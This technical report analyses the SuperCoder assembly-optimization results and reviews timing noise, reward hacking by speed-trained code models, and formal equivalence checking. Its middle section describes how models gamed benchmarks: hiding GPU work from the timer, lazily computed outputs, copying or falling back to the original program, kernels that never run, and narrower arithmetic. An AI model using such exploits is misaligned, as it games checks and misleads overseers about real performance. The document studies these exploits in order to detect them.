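| 75th percentile | 1.64 ± 0.08 |
| Average | 1.46 ± 0.12 |

An interval of ±0.12 over five runs means the average speedup across 200 programs moved by about 0.1 from run to run. If the programs' errors were independent, each program's speedup would have to vary by about 1.4 to cause that, which is more than the typical speedup itself. A few programs with extreme and unstable ratios are a better explanation. A single program going from 10 times as fast to 30 times as fast raises the average by 0.1, so the median is safer to quote.

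An average of speedup ratios also overstates the time saved. If two programs each take 1 second with gcc -O3, and the model halves the time of one and doubles the time of the other, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, but the total time rises from 2 seconds to 2.5. If the user keeps gcc's version of the program that slowed down, its ratio counts as 1 and the average rises to 1.5, but the total time falls only from 2 seconds to 1.5, a speedup of 1.33.

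A rough estimate from SuperCoder's percentiles is that, if all 200 programs originally took the same time, the whole set would run about 1.39 times as fast, saving 28% of the time. A uniform speedup of 1.46 would save 32%. The real saving depends mostly on the programs that run longest, which neither figure weights more heavily.

### Speed among the correct programs

The reported average combines how often a model writes correct code with how fast that code is. To separate them, let p be the pass rate. Since every failure counts as 1,

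average among correct programs = (reported average − (1 − p)) / p.

| Model | Passes | Reported average | Correct programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 1.30 | 1.81 |
| llm-compiler-13b | 59.5% | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.5% | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 61.4% | 1.10 | 1.16 |

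Correct programs that ran slower than the baseline still count as 1 here, so the true averages are somewhat lower.

The last column shows that training made the correct code faster as well as preventing failures. If SuperCoder passed on 95% of programs but its correct code were only as fast as the starting model's, its reported average would be about 1.15. So most of the increase from 1.10 to 1.46 comes from faster code, assuming the programs the starting model failed on would have been about as easy to speed up as the others.

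The column can't rank the models, because each one passed on a different set of programs. SuperCoder and Claude Opus 4 must both have passed on at least 93 of the 200 programs. Comparing the two on the programs they both passed would show which writes faster code when both are correct.

### Do most of the gains have one cause?

Claude Opus 4's median speedup is 1.58, so nearly all of its 103 correct programs must have had at least about that speedup. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4's 75th percentile is 1.95, so about 50 of its 74 correct programs ran at least 1.95 times as fast as gcc's.

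Start-up time makes such uniform gains even harder to explain. If start-up took 45% of the baseline's time, the calculation itself would have to run three times as fast as gcc's to give a total speedup of 1.58. Claude Opus 4 would have had to achieve this in nearly every program it got right. The published divisor search shows no sign of such a gain.

Most of the gains probably share a cause, though this is an inference from summary figures. Removing the stack canary can't be that cause, because too few rewrites do it and it saves almost no time. Claude Opus 4 may have found a weakness common to the code gcc generates for most contest programs. Or the researchers may have timed the baselines and the rewrites under different conditions, for example with other jobs running on the machine during only one set of timings. They don't say whether they timed each rewrite alongside its baseline.

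The starting model's results are evidence against a measurement error that favors every candidate. Such an error would have made even copies of the baseline look faster, but the model's 75th percentile speedup is 1.00, so at most about 50 of its 123 correct programs were measurably faster than the baseline. This evidence covers only the session in which the researchers timed that model.

The three models added in the second version of the paper, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, have the highest average speedups on correct programs among models not trained for this task. They are newer, so they may simply write faster code. SuperCoder and its starting model had nearly the same speedups in both versions, which suggests that the setup did not change much.

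On the 200 randomly chosen programs, the average speedup among correct programs was lower for Claude Opus 4 but higher for SuperCoder. These opposite changes are harder to explain by a difference in the programs than changes in the same direction would be.

The researchers could test for a shared error by submitting each baseline, unchanged, as if it were a model's answer, then assembling, linking and timing it in the same session as the real candidates, in random order. If the unchanged baselines show an average speedup of 1.00, the gains come from the rewrites. If they average 1.4, most of SuperCoder's speedup is measurement error.

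### How unreliable are timings of short programs?

Chambon and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models to write fast solutions to contest problems. The original tests for their final set of training problems came from AlphaCode's dataset, which also supplied SuperCoder's inputs. Programs averaged 0.088 seconds on these tests, and 95% of runs finished within 0.145 seconds. A disturbance of a few tens of milliseconds could therefore change which of two solutions looked faster.

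The original tests also failed to separate fast programs from slow ones. Chambon and colleagues kept a problem for speed training only if the running times of correct human solutions varied by at least about 30% of the typical time. At most 3.8% of problems qualified with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with newly generated large inputs. Different people's solutions often use different algorithms, so their running times probably vary more than those of two assembly versions of the same program. SuperCoder's data should be better in this respect, because Wei and colleagues chose programs that gcc sped up a lot.

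The machine used for timing mattered even more. Chambon and colleagues first timed programs on the computers that were also running the training. When they timed the same code again, its rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, nearly enough to turn a median solution into one of the fastest or slowest. They couldn't correct these timings afterwards, because a formula fitted to convert them into timings from a separate, isolated cluster predicted worse than always guessing the average.

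Even the isolated cluster sped up and slowed down over time. The rank correlation between stored timings and fresh ones, which would be 1 if both put the programs in the same order, was only 0.54. Correcting for the cluster's changing speed raised it to 0.96. For their final evaluation, the researchers ran the tests from all problems and models in random order, so that a slow period would affect every model about equally. They also ran human solutions alongside the tests as a reference.

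Wei and colleagues don't mention using a separate computer to time SuperCoder's candidates during training. If training and timing shared a processor, the rewards may have been very noisy. That noise would slow learning but wouldn't necessarily bias the final evaluation, which they could have run on an otherwise idle machine.

Chambon and colleagues also tried a simple reward for speed, in which a correct program earned more the less time it took. With the original tests, this barely helped:

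| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, reward for correctness only | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Original tests, reward for speed | 44.9% | 18.9% |
| Added tests, reward for correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Added tests, reward for speed | 43.1% | 21.7% |
| Added tests, reward for ranking in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% |

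The speed figures compare each program with human solutions to the same problem. In the two speed-reward rows, the reward changes in proportion to running time.

SuperCoder's main reward is of the same simple kind, and its tests come from the same project, yet its correct programs went from 1.16 to 1.48 times as fast as the baseline. The difference in tasks could explain this, since Chambon and colleagues' models had to write a whole solution, whereas SuperCoder edits a working program and is always measured against it. Still, it is surprising that SuperCoder improved so much in speed with a reward based on short tests when those models improved so little with a similar one. This is another reason to want a check with unchanged baselines.

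Chambon and colleagues also cite Shypula, Madaan and colleagues' work on code edits, which found that timing identical code produced apparent speedups of 1.91, more than SuperCoder's 75th-percentile speedup. This shows how large an error on one pair of programs can be, but not how often such errors occur. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues measured speed on a simulated processor rather than a real one. Wei and colleagues preferred real hardware because a simulator may not match it, and accept that some noise remains even after repeated runs.

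### Speed that depends on where the code sits

Repeated runs can agree closely and still be misleading. In *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) studied details of an experiment that seem irrelevant to speed, such as the order in which the linker combines a program's files and the total size of the environment variables (settings, such as the user's name, that Linux passes to every program).

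Neither detail changes the program's instructions, but both can move code or data to different memory addresses. A processor fetches instructions and data in fixed-size blocks, so a loop that fits in one block may run faster than the same loop spread over two. Linux stores environment variables next to the stack, so a longer user name can shift the stack and change how a program's variables line up with these blocks.

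Mytkowicz and colleagues found that such details could reverse a conclusion about whether an optimization helps. They call this measurement bias. Unlike noise, it stays the same from run to run, so repeating the measurement does not remove it. They also surveyed 133 recent papers from four conferences on compilers and computer architecture, and found that none of those with experimental results dealt with the problem adequately.

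Rewriting assembly nearly always moves code, because adding or deleting one instruction shifts everything after it. In the divisor search, for instance, Claude Opus 4 removed the padding gcc had placed before a loop. Some of SuperCoder's gains could come from where the code happens to land in memory. Training would reward such a gain like any other, provided it recurred in enough programs to learn from. The program really would be faster on that machine, but the advantage could disappear after a change to the C library or even to an environment variable.

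These effects are unlikely to explain the whole result. A change of position should slow down about as many programs as it speeds up, unless the model has learned which positions are good. Such a change can't easily give 150 out of 190 programs a speedup of at least 1.17.

As a remedy, Mytkowicz and colleagues propose varying the setup at random and averaging the results. For SuperCoder, one could time every baseline and candidate with 30 different environment sizes. With 13 runs for each test, this comes to about 1.4 million runs, or less than half an hour at 1 ms each. They also recommend causal analysis, which means changing the suspected cause directly and checking whether the effect follows. If a rewrite seems faster because gcc's padding is gone, one can remove only the padding from the baseline and time it again.

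### Which gcc -O3?

A speedup also depends on the program at the other end of the ratio. The published baseline includes security features that are not part of -O3, and gcc probably built it for a wide range of processors. Other builds of the same C programs would help to identify where the gains come from:

| Build to time alongside the candidates | What it would separate out |
|---|---|
| Original baseline, submitted as a candidate | Errors in the timing procedure |
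| gcc -O3 with -fno-stack-protector and -U_FORTIFY_SOURCE | Gains from dropping canaries and checked calls |
| gcc -O3 with -march=native | Gains from newer instructions |
| clang -O3 | Gains that another compiler already provides |

The build without protections would probably be barely faster than the original, but it would show whether users are giving up security for a measurable speedup.

Allowing gcc to use newer instructions could matter more. For the plain x86-64 target, gcc's vector instructions process 16 bytes at a time. Most recent processors can handle 32, so a model that uses the wider instructions could nearly double the speed of a suitable loop. With -march=native, gcc could often do the same. If SuperCoder's lead disappeared against that build, a user could get the same speedup by adding one option to the gcc command, without risking wrong answers from a model's rewrite.

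Compiling SuperCoder's programs with clang would test whether the model has found improvements that compilers in general miss. If clang's code ran much faster than gcc's, that would also help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained so much less over clang in Mikek and colleagues' experiment than over gcc in this one.

The candidates should also run on a second machine with a different processor, because an instruction that is fast on one processor can be slow on another. gcc's generic tuning is a compromise between many processors, while SuperCoder's reward depended on speed on the researchers' hardware. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to other machines, because the model may have learned to exploit features of the training machine such as the size of its cache, the fast memory inside the processor.

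None of this would take long, since timing one more build of all 200 programs requires about 23,000 runs of several milliseconds each, or a few minutes in total.

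## Have models trained on speed rewards exploited weak checks?

Several models trained on speed rewards have exploited weak checks, but nobody has shown that SuperCoder did. The best-documented cases involve code for graphics processors (GPUs). Some of it did work that the timer didn't measure, and some left the slow part to the original program.

### What is known for x86 assembly

Wei and colleagues classified the changes Claude Opus 4 made, but published no such analysis of SuperCoder, before or after training. It is therefore unknown whether SuperCoder engaged in reward hacking.

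The missing stack canaries don't establish that training on a speed reward led a model to exploit weak checks. Claude Opus 4 often removed them, even though Wei and colleagues never trained it on their reward. If SuperCoder removes them too, it may have inherited the behavior from its starting model. Training would be a likely cause only if the removals were more common after training than before.

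SILO, an earlier x86 system that learned by imitation, learned to delete branches because its checks had wrongly accepted such code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes the general risk that, when tests define the reward, a model learns to pass them rather than to preserve the program's behavior.

### Work hidden from the timer

Most of the GPU research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model is given a working program in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and must write faster GPU code, known as a kernel. The rewards resemble SuperCoder's in that incorrect code earns nothing and correct code earns more the faster it runs.

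*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 of the 250 programs from the first training attempt (32.8%) exploited a flaw in the timing. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so when a program moved its work to other streams, the timer stopped before that work was finished.

The reported overall speedup was 18x, which the researchers call entirely artificial. They changed the timing code to wait for every stream, and their final model had an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. If the 168 programs in the first attempt that didn't exploit the timing code also averaged 3.12x, the other 82 must have averaged nearly 50x.

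Users on GitHub found a second exploit. The code returned an object that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timing had ended. Li and colleagues responded by checking, before stopping the clock, that the output was an ordinary array with its own memory. They already tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, but testing more inputs couldn't have caught either exploit, because the outputs were correct.

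The model also shrank the problem, for example by processing fewer items at a time. In other cases, it reused old results when a new input had the same memory address as an earlier one. These results were usually wrong, but a few were close enough to pass. The researchers give no counts for either exploit.

As a general defense against cheating, CUDA-L1 used a second model to inspect the code whenever the reward jumped, and limited how much any one result could count. A large speedup isn't proof of cheating, though. One legitimate CUDA-L1 program ran 64 times as fast because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with scaling each row.

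### Leaving the work to the original program

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct kernel a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace. It also wrote faulty GPU code with a fallback to PyTorch in case the code failed.

They think this happens when a task is too hard for the model. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and earn nothing, and the other is a copy, which earns 1.3. Under GRPO, the copy gets an advantage of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so training strongly reinforces copying.

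The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which at first rewrote only the steps that needed little computation and left the heavier ones to PyTorch. They then tightened the rules, giving zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or a fallback.

Baronio and colleagues also found a flaw in KernelBench's correctness check. The check ran the original program first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass, because the memory still held the rest from the original program. Running the new kernel first fixed this. They don't report how many tasks any of these problems affected.

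SuperCoder's training created less incentive to exploit weak checks. Its starting model already passed the tests on 61.4% of programs, so genuine attempts usually earned some reward. Copying gcc's assembly is also a legitimate answer, because it leaves the user no worse off.

### Training with and without a check

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled experiment in *Dr. Kernel*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU code. In one version, they counted a candidate as wrong if none of its Triton kernels ran. This caught programs that defined a kernel, never called it, and skipped the real calculation.

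The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the model trained with it kept improving well past that point. The researchers evaluated both models with the check, so the difference reflects a loss of useful ability and not just stricter scoring.

Models can exploit weak checks without being trained for speed. Liu and colleagues also examined AutoTriton, which other researchers had trained for correctness alone, and found exploits in about 10% of its code on one level of KernelBench. If SuperCoder has learned to exploit its tests, the pass requirement could have contributed as much as the speed reward.

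*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of exploit, including a kernel that only adds zero to a result. To catch these exploits, the researchers trace whether the program can reach a custom kernel, then ask another copy of GPT-5 to look for fake work.

### A weak check that may be good enough

In *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues trained a model to write C code that multiplies two 256-by-256 matrices. Like SuperCoder's code, it runs on ordinary processors. The reward was the measured speed of the calculation, and the model was penalized heavily for calling ready-made matrix libraries.

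The correctness check covered only 105 of the 65,536 numbers in the result, 100 of them at random positions. Skipping work would still be a poor strategy, because a program that left out 1% of the numbers would appear about 1% faster but pass only 37% of the time. In the first experiment, the best program after training used ordinary methods, such as dividing the loops among processor cores.

SuperCoder's tests offer less protection, since an error that appears only for large inputs may never cost it any reward.

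### Audits from 2026

The clearest counts come from *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), in which automatic checks and a language model rejected 589 (14.5%) of the GPU programs that AI agents submitted. The agents were not being trained on these benchmark tasks, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of training.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined programs that had already survived stricter testing. After the researchers corrected the baseline and added hidden tests, 453 programs still ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models then reviewed them:

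| Result of the review | Programs |
|---|---|
| Both flagged it, real exploit | 4 |
| Both flagged it, legitimate use of known array sizes | 2 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Only 0.9% were confirmed exploits, so hidden tests seem to work well against tricks that look deliberate. The programs flagged by one reviewer are more relevant to SuperCoder. The eight that Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra that happened to give acceptable answers on the hidden tests. Most of the 34 that GPT flagged differed from the original in edge cases, such as inputs that aren't valid numbers.

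Other audits found exploits when agents optimized larger pieces of software. In *PerfAgent* (2026), the most common exploit was to store a result during the timing loop and return it again. One benchmark's own detector missed common exploits when used alone.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also found shortcuts behind some large speedups, but its limited manual review does not show how often they occur. It notes that tailoring a program to one fixed workload can be good engineering. A fair test replaces the known inputs with equivalent ones and checks whether the speedup remains.

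### Slower programs without any cheating

Training for speed can also produce slow code. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write efficient Python for 300 contest-style test problems. They compared its running times with those of human solutions:

| Outcome | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 0.67% | 8.00% |
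| Within the human range | 27.00% | 46.33% |
| Slower than every human solution | 0.33% | 7.33% |
| Failed the tests | 72.00% | 38.33% |

After training, the number of correct solutions slower than every human solution rose from 1 to 22. Their share of all correct solutions also rose, from about 1% to 12%, so the increase isn't just due to more programs being correct. However, the trained model had eight rounds to revise its code, so training may not be the only cause.

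Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to exploration, in which the model tries more unusual solutions and some turn out badly. Their reward may also have contributed, because it gives separate credit for correctness, and a slow program that replaces a failing one still earns that credit in full.

SuperCoder's published figures could hide a similar effect, because they count any program slower than gcc's as having a speedup of 1. The 25th-percentile speedup is 1.17, so up to about 40 of the 190 correct programs could be slower than gcc's.

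### Which exploits could work on x86?

The four most common exploits in *SOL-ExecBench* show why GPU rates don't carry over directly:

| GPU exploit | Programs | Could it work in SuperCoder's setup? |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise arithmetic | 259 | Yes, for example 32-bit totals in place of 64-bit ones |
| Replacing the timing function | 134 | No, the timer is a separate program |
| Hiding work in other streams | 100 | Not in this form |
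| Returning stored results | 67 | Not from memory, since each run starts afresh |

A CPU doesn't have GPU streams, and a program normally finishes its calculation before it exits. A candidate could in principle start a second process to do the work and exit early, but that would require system calls that the baseline almost certainly lacks, so a text search would find them.

A candidate also can't exploit reused output memory in SuperCoder. The tests compare its printed text with answers recorded earlier, and leaving part of its memory untouched won't print those answers.

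Weak tests and deleted checks are just as much a problem for assembly, as SILO's missing branches show. Timing artifacts also affect assembly, but in a different form. A candidate can earn a higher reward through random noise or a lucky position in memory, without hiding any work.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would compare SuperCoder with its starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using the same programs, prompt and sampling settings. Researchers would classify every change each model makes to gcc's assembly, including removed stack canaries, narrower arithmetic and deleted branches.

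They should compare the two models on programs that both get right. There must be at least about 113 of these among the 200 evaluation programs. For canaries, they should count only programs whose baseline has one. A text search can identify most of these removals, but people would need to check the harder cases, given how often the two reviewers in *KernelBench-Verified* disagreed.

The second part is to run both models' passing programs on fresh inputs. Under a rule from *SpecBench* (2026), a program counts as an exploit if it is faster than the baseline on the known tests but is no faster, or fails, on private ones. The rule would need a margin for timing noise when applied to short contest programs. It would also miss canary removal, which doesn't change the answers or slow the program on new valid inputs.

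A higher failure rate after training would not by itself show reward hacking, because the trained model could fail more often just by editing more programs. The starting model probably returns many near-copies of the baseline, which are almost always correct. Suppose one in 25 edited programs has a hidden error, whichever model wrote it. If the starting model edits 25 of its correct-looking programs and SuperCoder edits 175, we would expect one hidden error from the starting model and seven from SuperCoder.

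Researchers therefore have to compare edits of the same kind. If 4% of the starting model's loop changes fail on fresh inputs and 15% of SuperCoder's do, training has probably favored unsafe changes. If both rates are 4%, the extra errors are a side effect of more ambitious editing. The comparison should also include some of the 7,872 training programs, because the reward could directly favor code that fits their tests.

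Another test would be to train SuperCoder again with zero reward for any candidate that drops a canary or fails on a larger set of inputs. If the new model's code is just as fast, the original speedup didn't depend on those shortcuts. If it is much slower, the shortcuts probably contributed to the speedup, although ruling out chance would take several training runs of each version.

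## Can a proof take the place of the tests?

A proof can take the place of the tests for short stretches of assembly without loops. A solver can often decide within a minute whether a rewrite of such code matches the original on every input. Complete programs like SuperCoder's are much harder to verify because they contain loops and call library functions. The systems that prove changes to larger pieces of code work on a compiler's intermediate code or in a language designed for proofs.

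### How a solver compares two fragments

Take this fragment, which starts with a number x in %rdi and a number y in %rsi:

```
        movq  %rdi, %rax    # rax = x
        addq  %rsi, %rax    # rax = x + y
        subq  %rsi, %rax    # rax = x + y - y
```

Suppose a model proposes to keep only the first line. A test would run both versions on particular numbers. An equivalence check leaves the numbers unknown:

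1. Give every register and memory location a symbol as its starting value, the same one for both versions.
2. Run both versions on the symbols. %rax then holds an expression instead of a number: x + y − y in the original and x in the rewrite.
3. Write a formula which states that the results differ: x + y − y ≠ x, in 64-bit arithmetic.
4. Ask an SMT solver for values of x and y that make the formula true.

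No such values exist here. Even if x + y is too large for 64 bits and wraps around, subtracting y wraps it back. The solver reports that the formula has no solution, which proves the two versions equal for all 2^128 pairs of inputs. In other cases the solver may return a counterexample, or it may run out of time without determining whether the versions are equal.

The answer depends on which outputs the formula compares. `subq` updates the zero flag, which records whether its result was zero, and `movq` leaves that flag unchanged. If a later `je` reads the flag, the formula has to include it, and the solver finds a counterexample where x = 5 and the flag is already set. The original code then clears the flag, but the rewrite leaves it set.

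Branches make symbolic execution slow, because the tool must follow both sides of any branch on an unknown value. Intel's manual defines `popcnt` as a loop that examines 64 bits one by one. A literal translation doubles the number of paths at every bit, so a single instruction produces 2^64 of them. In *sail-x86*, the formal description of x86-64, most such branches were removed from the instruction definitions, and a solver was used to prove that the new definitions matched the old ones. The share of code stretches that could be executed symbolically within 60 seconds rose from 76% to 92%.

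### 789 rewrites of handwritten assembly

A proof about assembly is only as good as the description of the processor it relies on, as SILO's faulty verifiers showed. *sail-x86*, one such description, covers 4,043 of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual. Its results were compared with those of an AMD and an Intel processor in about 140,000 tests each, and it ran Linux and Windows 95. *sail-x86* also reports an error in the manual. According to the manual's pseudocode, shifting a 32-bit register left by zero places changes nothing, but real processors clear the upper half of the 64-bit register. A rewrite proved correct using the manual could therefore fail on a real processor.

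The researchers then collected 377,716 lines of handwritten assembly from seven widely used programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. They cut the code into blocks of 4 to 60 instructions with no jumps in or out. For each of 5,446 blocks, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a version with fewer instructions, which it had to work out without running any code. It proposed 789 rewrites and left the other blocks alone:

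| Result of the check | Rewrites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 714 | 90.5% |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 41 | 5.2% |
| Unresolved within the time limit | 29 | 3.7% |
| Did not assemble | 5 | 0.6% |

The proved rewrites removed 1,436 of the 12,186 instructions in their blocks, or about two out of 17 in a typical block. In 63 of the rewrites, the model only deleted instructions that the block didn't need. In 168, it used the same kinds of instruction but fewer of them, and in the other 483 it introduced new kinds. The researchers counted instructions but did not measure speed, so some of the shorter versions may be no faster.

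Of the 41 refuted rewrites, 39 deleted an instruction such as `addq $32, %rsp`, which frees stack space after a function call, as if the stack pointer were no longer needed. The check detected the difference because it always compares the stack pointer.

Tests would probably have caught most of these 39 errors, because a wrong stack pointer usually crashes the program. So the 5.2% doesn't measure how often tests miss an error. Apart from the stack pointer mistakes, the solver refuted only two of the 716 rewrites it could decide. The model was given a list of the registers that later code reads. If the stack pointer wasn't on that list, adding it might prevent nearly all of the refuted rewrites.

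The researchers describe three rewrites from a separate, similar experiment, one for each outcome. The proved one comes from an image library and computes a weighted average of a pixel s and its neighbor l:

(3s + l + 1) / 4, rounded down.

The original code takes 27 instructions, because it first widens each 8-bit pixel to 16 bits to make room for 3 × s. The model's version takes 13 and stays in 8 bits. It averages s and l, rounding up, and then averages the result with s, rounding down. For s = 10 and l = 7, the original computes 38 / 4 and rounds it down to 9. The model's version gets 9 from both averages. Rounding up both times would give 10. The solver proved that the two methods agree for every pair of pixels, which isn't obvious.

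The refuted example divides the product of two 8-bit numbers by 255. FFmpeg's original code rounds the result down, but the model replaced it with a well-known shortcut that rounds to the nearest whole number. For 128 × 1, the original gives 0 and the shortcut gives 1. The results differ for roughly half of all inputs, so nine random tests would almost certainly have exposed this error as well.

The unresolved example multiplies numbers in a special arithmetic used for encryption. As a formula, the multiplication becomes a huge circuit of AND and XOR operations, which solvers handle badly. STOKE's validator had similar trouble with ordinary 64-bit multiplication.

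This check also holds for "every input" only under certain conditions. It covers memory only within a 256-byte window around each address the block uses, and it sets registers used as array indexes to small fixed values. It can't handle floating-point arithmetic, loops, or several processors working on the same memory.

### From fragments to whole programs

A proof method that can't handle loops can't check most of the rewrites in the SuperCoder paper. About two thirds of Claude Opus 4's correct programs restructured a loop, and a restructured loop often can't be matched block by block with the original.

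Some loops are still easy to check. Wei reports in the thesis that a superoptimizer has formally verified that the bit-counting loop is equivalent to `popcnt`. That loop makes at most 64 passes, so a check that follows 64 passes covers every input. SILO's limit of four passes covers only numbers below 16, but even that would be enough to refute the three-term bit counter, which fails at 8.

A loop over a list of any length has no such limit. A proof then needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass, like the relation that Churchill and colleagues guessed from test runs. Language models can help find one. Wei describes Quokka, a system in which a model suggests an invariant for a C program, and a solver checks that it holds and then uses it to prove a goal. With GPT-5.2, Quokka made verification at least 1.2 times as fast on 81 of 866 problems. Of 546 failed suggestions, the solver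 refuted only 56 and timed out on the rest. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the solver accept a wrong program. Quokka's goals concerned single programs, but equivalence proofs need invariants too.

Library calls are another obstacle. A verifier can treat a function such as `scanf` as a black box and require both versions to make the same calls in the same order with the same arguments. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* suggests treating input and output similarly, by modeling a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it makes. If the calls had to match exactly, Claude Opus 4's divisor search would fail, because it calls `printf` where gcc's version calls `__printf_chk`. To avoid this, someone would first have to add a rule to the verifier that the two print the same text.

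### A verifier in the reward

A compiler's intermediate code is easier to verify than assembly. In *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026), Fang, Kang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to optimize functions in LLVM's intermediate code. They built the reward around Alive2, a tool that turns two versions of such a function into a formula for an SMT solver.

Rewriting the intermediate code avoids several faults that can occur when rewriting assembly. The compiler still chooses the registers, follows the calling convention and inserts stack canaries when it later produces the assembly. Unlike assembly, the intermediate code also marks additions that must not overflow, so a verifier can tell where the original program's behavior is undefined.

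The researchers used LLVM's instcombine pass, which applies thousands of small simplifications, as the example to learn from. During the main correctness training, the reward for the model's final answer was

r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the original, and m is 1 if it matches instcombine's output exactly. Each is otherwise 0. The last term, b, measures how similar the text is to instcombine's output, from 0 to 1. For example:

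| Answer | t | a | m | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format, nothing in common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar to instcombine's, but wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Similar and proved equivalent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Identical to instcombine's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

SuperCoder's main reward was zero for an incorrect program. The partial credit here makes sense because the untrained Qwen model rarely produced a correct optimization to reinforce.

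The model also learned from Alive2's error messages. During a first round of GRPO training, the researchers collected the model's failed attempts and the error messages for them. They then trained the model to write an attempt, predict Alive2's result, and give a corrected version. In further GRPO training, the model earned extra reward when its prediction matched Alive2's result.

In the last stage, they rewarded speed. Let u be the estimated running time of the unoptimized code divided by that of the candidate. Without a proof, or if u is 1 or less, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

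((u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ, but at most 1,

where U is a high but typical speedup for instcombine and γ is greater than 1. If U and γ were both 2, a speedup of 1.1 would earn 0.01, one of 1.5 would earn 0.25, and anything from 2 upward would earn 1. Returning the code unchanged earns nothing, whereas SuperCoder's reward gives 1 for a copy. A model trained this way has no safe answer to fall back on.

The researchers tested the result on 4,386 functions:

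| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent and changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Unchanged copy | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Valid code, but not equivalent | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Alive2 could not decide | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The share of wrong but valid programs rose slightly, because the trained model changes far more functions. Among the changed functions that Alive2 could decide, the error rate fell from about 20% to 6%. A compiler that uses the model can discard the remaining errors by running Alive2 on every answer and keeping the original code when there is no proof.

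Fang and colleagues report that the model's optimized code is 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine's. The model's version was faster than instcombine's for 20.1% of functions and slower for 22.6%. These figures are estimates, calculated by adding up a typical delay for each instruction. They can't be compared with SuperCoder's 1.46, which is a measured speedup over gcc -O3.

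The share of cases the verifier couldn't decide, 1.5%, would probably also be much higher for ordinary programs. The researchers excluded functions from both the training and test sets if Alive2 timed out on instcombine's own rewrite. Instcombine also makes few changes to loops. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* cites LLM-Vectorizer, which uses a language model to rewrite loops so that they process several values at once. Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs in that work.

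Alive2 checks only a limited number of loop iterations, and Fang and colleagues found a couple of cases where it gave the wrong answer, probably for this reason. They also report that Alive2 quite often proves instcombine's own output wrong. A strict proof requirement can therefore demand more than a widely used compiler achieves in practice.

### Proofs outside training

Two systems from autumn 2026 require a proof but do not use it in training. One checks a model's output with Alive2, and the other has an AI agent write the proof.

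In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) trained a version of Code Llama to imitate Wyvern, an optimizer that delays computing a function's argument until the function uses it. This saves time if the argument often goes unused. The model learned from Wyvern's examples alone. After training, Alive2 checked each of the model's rewrites. If a check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

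The checks rejected the model's first attempt for 19 programs, and the model repaired all of them in two to nine rounds. In 17 of them, the only problem was invalid code. The researchers found no accepted rewrite that changed a program's behavior. But Wyvern's code was faster on about 90% of the benchmarks, and the model's programs took nearly twice as long on average. On about three quarters of the benchmarks, the model changed fewer functions than Wyvern and its program ran slower.

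Singh and colleagues attribute this caution to both the training data and the verifier. The training data is the more convincing explanation, because Wyvern had changed only 615 of the 2,307 functions in it, so the model mostly saw examples of unchanged code. The verifier explanation is hard to reconcile with their setup, because the model never saw the verifier's verdicts during training and rarely had an answer rejected afterwards.

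The agents in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* made much larger changes. They worked in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Given a function f, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a faster function f′ and a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. A small, trusted part of Lean called the kernel checked each proof. These proofs can use induction to cover loops and recursion of any length.

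The agents found a faster version and proved it correct for 156 of 189 standalone functions. The median speedup across all 189 was only 1.12×, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. One function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every combination of elements, so each extra element could double the work. The agent replaced this search with a table that stores the best result from each position onward, and proved that every entry matches the result of the original search. The new version ran about 4,468 times as fast on the benchmark inputs.

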